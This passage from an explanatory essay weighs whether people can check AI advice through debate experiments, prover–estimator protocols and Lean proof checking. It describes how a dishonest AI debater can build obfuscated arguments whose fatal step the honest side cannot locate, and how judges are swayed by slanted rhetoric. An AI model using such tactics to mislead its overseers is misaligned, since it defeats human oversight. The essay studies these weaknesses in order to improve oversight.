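The newest results, from October 2026, are mixed. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories. Slanted rhetoric moved their verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific developments that few people know about.

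In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue about COVID-19 claims, with 448 sessions of each kind. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, many of them from New York University's debate team, who argued over questions about short stories the judges had not read.

| Experiment | Judges right before and after a debate | Judges right before and after a single adviser |
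|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Michael and colleagues | about 50% → 84% | about 50% → 74% |

Debate helped in all three experiments, but the judges in the newest one still did not do very well. They began below 50 percent partly because the researchers had given about half of them a false belief about the topic. The percentages imply about 90 judges in that group, too few to show that 57.6 percent accuracy was better than chance. Combining group members' votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Having the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

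The gain in 2023 was large partly because debaters could show the judge short quotes from the stories, which software confirmed were genuine. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than a single adviser. Two AIs debating a halt could quote laws and budgets, but no document can show how China would respond.

A single adviser did the most damage by talking people out of correct answers. In the COVID-19 experiment, when a wrong adviser contradicted judges who had been right, only 49.3 percent of them kept their correct answers. The consultants who questioned GPT-4 about the clothing company faced similar pressure.

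But an adviser who is wrong half the time is an unusually bad one. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges ended up right about 84 percent of the time when the single adviser argued for the truth and 37 percent when it did not. If the adviser argues for the truth with probability p, the judges' accuracy is:

0.84 × p + 0.37 × (1 − p)

When p is above about 0.7, this is higher than the 70.1 percent for debate. If judges reacted in the same way to a better adviser, debate would therefore help only with an AI that was wrong more than about 30 percent of the time. A government knows an AI's error rate on questions with known answers, but not on questions such as whether to halt AI training. Debate gives some protection if the error rate on such questions turns out to be high.

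Debate gives much less protection against errors that both AIs share, because neither has a good reason to challenge them. Shared errors can affect AI judges too. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss what they had read. Panels drawn from different models improved from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, while panels of copies of one model went from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

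People may also become less able to judge these debates as the debaters improve. In 2025, Engels and colleagues compared four ways for a weaker AI to supervise a stronger one. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less often as the stronger AI improved.

### Flaws that neither side can find

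*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but could not identify the faulty step.

The enormous number RSA-2048 illustrates the problem. A standard test quickly shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has prime factors can pick a number X and claim that there are none below X and none above it. At least one claim is false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could use that to find the factors. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater divides each range into smaller ones, and nearly every small range the judge examines will indeed contain no factor.

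A judge could learn to distrust this argument because it looks so unlike an honest one. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart because the honest ones were also long. In two honest arguments, the debaters had written out about 30 steps each, which was less than half of the total. The judge often needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step to side with the honest debater on it.

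An AI often cannwrite out every step for the judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI's own reasoning may be short while a version that people can check is too long for the AI to produce. The judge then sees only a small part of that version.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and fails because one of them is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 percent chance of finding the error. Now suppose the argument fails only if at least 200 steps are wrong. If it fails, 20 random checks will find at least one error about 99 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 0.99.

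Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive many errors. They believe that many important decisions have no such argument behind them. The ten-step case for a halt is small enough to search, but it is not robust because every step is essential. If each step depends on hundreds of assumptions in a computer model of AI progress, the case is also too large to search.

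A decision can be good without such an argument. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90 percent confident far more often than they can write out an argument a layperson could check. Some of what experts know comes from seeing many cases, and they cannot break it into steps. A government that acted only on advice it could check step by step would reject some good advice.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

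Brown-Cohen and colleagues partly address the problem with a version of debate in which the honest side no longer has to find the flaw.

1. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. A second AI, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge.

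The prover gains if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error, and it gains more if the error is large.

Suppose the prover's claim depends on ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each a probability of 90 percent. If the prover picks one at random and says that 90 percent is too low, it will be right nine times out of ten, when the true value is 100 percent. It then gains 0.1. The other time, the subclaim is false and the prover loses 0.9. Its average gain is:

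0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover would also average 0 by saying that 90 percent is too high, so it gains nothing from a flaw it cannot locate. The estimator can still say that the whole claim is almost certainly false, because the claim is true only if all ten subclaims are true.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power. An earlier version of their main theorem contained an error, which three of them found and fixed.

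An honest prover can be sure of winning only under two further assumptions. The AI must know the answer to every subclaim, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims create only small doubts about the conclusion. In the formal definition, if each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A lower ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of published studies. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. For an argument with ten essential steps, ρ is 10, because any one error would break it. If each part has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion fails is at most 20 percent for the drug and 50 percent for the ten-step argument. The 50 percent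 is higher than the 40 percent calculated earlier because it covers the worst case, in which no two errors occur together.

If nobody can find a stable argument for a true conclusion, the estimator can defeat the argument for it by giving low probabilities to many subclaims. People would then reject some sound arguments but seldom accept unsound ones. Developers training an AI can tolerate this because they can withhold the reward. A government deciding whether to halt training cannot avoid the decision this way, because rejecting the argument for a halt lets training continue.

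The proof also assumes that the person answers the last question correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops this assumption for a person who questions a single AI. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If each happens 10 percent of the time, a false claim survives one round at most 20 percent of the time and three independent rounds less than 1 percent of the time. But the rounds will not be independent if the person misunderstands the subject in the same way each time.

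### Proofs that nobody has followed

Mathematicians depend on more results than any of them could verify personally, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Many now use Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013 in which people or AIs can write proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks the whole proof. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) explains that the proof's author doesn't have to be trustworthy as long as the kernel is.

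A proof with a million steps can be reliable even though every step is essential, because the kernel checks them all and almost never makes a mistake. But the kernel is still a program, and programmers have had to fix at least one bug that undermined its guarantees.

OpenAI published 722 manuscripts about 372 mathematical problems on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but those three did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean would not have accepted a proof that relied on a wrong sign.

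Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement matches what its author meant. Xena, a blog about Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, by which no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. If someone writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers", the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

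Nobody could prove that version, so people would notice the mistake. It would be worse to write a statement that is true but much easier to prove than the intended one, because Lean would accept a correct proof of it even though it is the wrong theorem.

Lean code can also cover less than the paper it comes with. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not even state the paper's main result. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Lean has therefore not checked the main result, and OpenAI had not claimed that it had. In December, OpenAI claimed in six papers to have disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. A public build report indicates that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, a shape that the conjecture rules out. OpenAI also claims in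 the papers that there are infinitely many counterexamples, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

Sometimes even the statement is too long for anyone to check easily. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Understanding the formal statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who had checked them all carefully, and thought the best evidence for the statement being right was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support putting mathematics into Lean but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

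### Which parts of strategic advice have a proof checker

Code and calculations have the closest equivalent. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI translated a data-compression library into Lean and proved it correct for every possible input. An AI could similarly prove that a program for estimating the cost of a halt applies the formula its authors chose, but not that the inspectors' salaries entered into it are right.

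A program could also prove that a recommendation holds across a whole range of figures. Suppose advisers agree that the halt would cost between $30 billion and $50 billion and would lower the chance of a serious accident by between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. The value at which the halt becomes worthwhile then lies between these two figures:

lowest: $30 billion / 0.015 = $2 trillion

highest: $50 billion / 0.005 = $10 trillion

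On these considerations alone, a government should order the halt if it values avoiding the accident at more than $10 trillion, and should not if it values it at less than $2 trillion, wherever the true figures lie within the ranges. Only a government whose valuation falls between the two needs more precise estimates. However, the ranges themselves are a matter of judgment, and one AI model may have supplied all of them.

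Forecasts can only be checked later. For example, nobody can prove in advance how large the gap between Chinese and American AI will be. A lawyer or an engineer can rule out an option on a list, but nobody can confirm that the list includes the best option.

A program can check value judgments for consistency. For example, it could point out that a minister valued avoiding the accident at $5 trillion in one decision and $1 trillion in another, but it could not prove that either figure was right.

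Checking a frame is like reading a Lean statement to see whether it matches what its author meant. Mathematicians can usually compare the code with a precise theorem in a paper. But a government may still be working out what it wants, so it has nothing precise to compare the AI's question with. The advice could then answer the wrong question even if every step passed its check. For example, an AI might correctly show that a halt would lower the risk from new models when the minister was mainly worried about models that companies had already released.
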